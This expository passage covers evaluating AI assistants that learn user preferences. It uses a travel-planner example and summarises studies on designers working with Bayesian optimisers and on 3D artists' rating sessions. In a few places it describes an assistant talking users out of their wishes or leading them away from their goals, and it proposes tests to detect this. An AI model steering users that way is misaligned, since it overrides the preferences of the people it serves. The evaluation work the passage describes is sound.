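Suppose a traveller adds a museum on each of five days, then catches a cold and drops one stop each day. The assistant starts at even odds, uses the softmax rule with β = 0.5 and assumes that the goal never changes. It still suggests the museum after four dropped stops, switches to the park after the fifth, and suggests dropping a stop only after the sixth.

If the assistant instead allows a 10% chance each night that the goal has changed, it suggests the park after the traveller drops one stop, and suggests dropping another stop after the traveller has dropped two. But it also overreacts to accidents. If a traveller who still wanted full days dropped one stop by mistake, the assistant would suggest the park the next day instead of the museum.

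A good assistant would detect that the new behaviour conflicts with the old and ask, "Would you like quieter days from now on?" It should also keep whatever hasn't changed, such as the budget. The developer can measure regret against the traveller's new goal and add it up from the day of the change until the suggestions recover.

Liu and colleagues did something similar with ten people who used a tool for planning electricians' routes. After a task about minimising distance, the researchers asked them to balance the electricians' workloads as well, which was outside the tool's intended use. However, the researchers announced that change, whereas a traveller with a cold may not mention the cold.

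### A user who makes a known mistake

For this test, the developer can use two travellers who drop the same stop. The earlier traveller wants to see a lot but drops it because they think the day runs late, while the other drops it to slow down. Since they act alike, the assistant should tell both when the day ends and see whether they put the stop back.

The assistant passes if it gives the mistaken traveller a full day and the other traveller a quiet one. Restoring the stop for both would help the mistaken traveller but overrule the other. The developer has to score the plans against the travellers' hidden goals rather than their approval, because the mistaken traveller would approve of the wrong plan.

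### Designers with and without an optimiser

Simulations can't show what it is like to work with an assistant. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluations often overemphasise the machine's performance and neglect the human expert's role.

In *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022) asked 40 novice designers to tune a virtual reality technique for touching distant objects, which makes the virtual hand reach further than the real one. Two settings controlled the extra reach, and two controlled a vibration that signals contact. The aim was to touch targets quickly without overshooting them.

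Half of the designers adjusted the settings themselves for up to an hour. The other half worked with a Bayesian optimiser, which chose 40 designs one after another. These designers tested each design on 36 targets, then picked three from the Pareto-efficient ones.

| Average | Designers alone | With the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Time per target | 1.12 s | 1.19 s |
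| Time spent designing | 52 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Expressiveness score | 44.9 | 23.0 |
| Mental demand score | 14.9 | 8.4 |

The optimiser led to more accurate designs, with no significant difference in time per target. It also covered more of the range of possible designs, while some designers working alone said they spent most of their time on fine-tuning.

Practice may explain part of the gain in accuracy. The designers tested the final designs on themselves. By then, each designer in the optimiser group had touched 1,440 targets in formal tests, compared with about 450 for each designer working alone. The designers working alone had also tried around 260 designs informally, which would reduce the gap in total practice.

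Designers who used the optimiser felt much less agency (the sense that they were conducting the design) and ownership (the sense that the result was theirs) than those who worked without it. One wanted to reduce a particular setting but had no way to tell the optimiser. Another described the tests as "working for the AI". Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the final designs or confidence in them. Measuring only satisfaction would have missed both the better accuracy and the loss of agency.

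Chan and colleagues conclude that such optimisers can help novices when agency is not critical. The researchers set the goal in their study, so a designer who disagreed with the optimiser might have been wrong about what makes touching accurate. The lack of control would be more serious for a designer with an unstated goal, because the optimiser would have no way to learn that goal.

Later work suggests that designers can regain some control by making requests in words. In one such study, by Niwa and colleagues, only three of the 18 participants preferred to let the optimiser choose alone. Control may also help people judge the solutions they are offered. Liu and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments, feedback about the solver's progress led people to trust the solver too much, while letting them change solutions by hand brought their trust closer to an appropriate level.

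### Sessions that never settle

In the virtual-reality study, the computer measured speed and accuracy itself. When people have to supply the scores, the optimisation may not settle on a result. Ou, Buschek and colleagues (2022), in *The Human in the Infinite Loop*, followed two professional 3D artists who used an assistant for three months to simplify detailed models without spoiling their appearance. In each round, the artist rated four versions from 0 to 5, and Bayesian optimisation used the ratings to choose the next four.

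The artists asked for at least one more round in 134 sessions, and only 16 of these ended with a satisfactory result. This count leaves out 415 sessions that ended after the first round, some perhaps because the first result was good enough. In a laboratory study with 20 people, most of them beginners, 97 of 200 sessions ended with a satisfactory result. Only four of the 79 laboratory sessions long enough to test had a significant upward trend in ratings.

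The logs contain natural examples of both a changing goal and a mistake. One artist said he sometimes stopped giving higher scores because he had "decided on a different objective". In another case, an artist gave top marks to a wheel with a fault on its back because the screen showed the front. An artist also gave two identical models a 4 and a 1 in the same round.

Ou and colleagues mainly blame human judgement and the method's assumption that preferences are stable. A weak search could be another reason, since the optimiser had to tune nine settings, usually in only a handful of rounds. Running the same optimiser with a fixed, known goal would have helped separate the two explanations.

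They suggest letting users save results and return to them, telling users when the system is exploring, and occasionally showing an earlier result again to check for consistency. Ou and colleagues' later comparison of six interfaces also included an "I don't know" button, so that people without a preference didn't have to invent one.

### Which judgement should count

If users learn what they want during a session, the developer has to decide whether to judge the result by the goal users first stated, their satisfaction at the end or their later regret.

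Checking the result against the user's first statement is easy and would reveal an assistant that talks people out of their wishes, but it also penalises learning. If the assistant had insisted on the early start that the simulated parent wanted, the schedule would have been worth at most 0.668 to that parent instead of 0.748.

Satisfaction at the end allows for learning, but a traveller by then has seen the plan and not yet had the day. Developers also can't treat silence as satisfaction. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 conversations with AI systems and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failures. When the researchers substituted responses from newer models, there were far fewer failures, but most were still invisible in this sense.

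Users have the most experience to judge by when they are asked later whether they regret the result. Suppose two travellers both ask to see as much as possible, and both end up with a quiet day. One looked at the timetable and realised that a full day would be exhausting, while the other got tired of rejecting the assistant's suggestions and gave up. Both plans contradict the original request, and both travellers may say they are satisfied just because the planning is over. A week after the trip, the one who gave up is more likely to wish the day had been fuller.

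Developers should give the most weight to travellers' reports of regret when they can collect them, although these reports arrive late, many people won't reply, and rain can spoil a good plan. If developers randomly assign travellers to different versions of the assistant, the weather will, on average, affect each version's results about equally. But the assistant may still have changed the tastes by which travellers judge the trip.

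The traveller's first request is still worth keeping, so that the assistant can point out when the final plan departs from it and ask whether the traveller has changed their mind. To test the assistant, the developer can show the traveller three unlabelled plans at the end of the session: the final one, one the traveller made alone beforehand, and one that follows the first request. If many travellers choose the plan that follows their first request, the sessions are probably leading people away from what they want.
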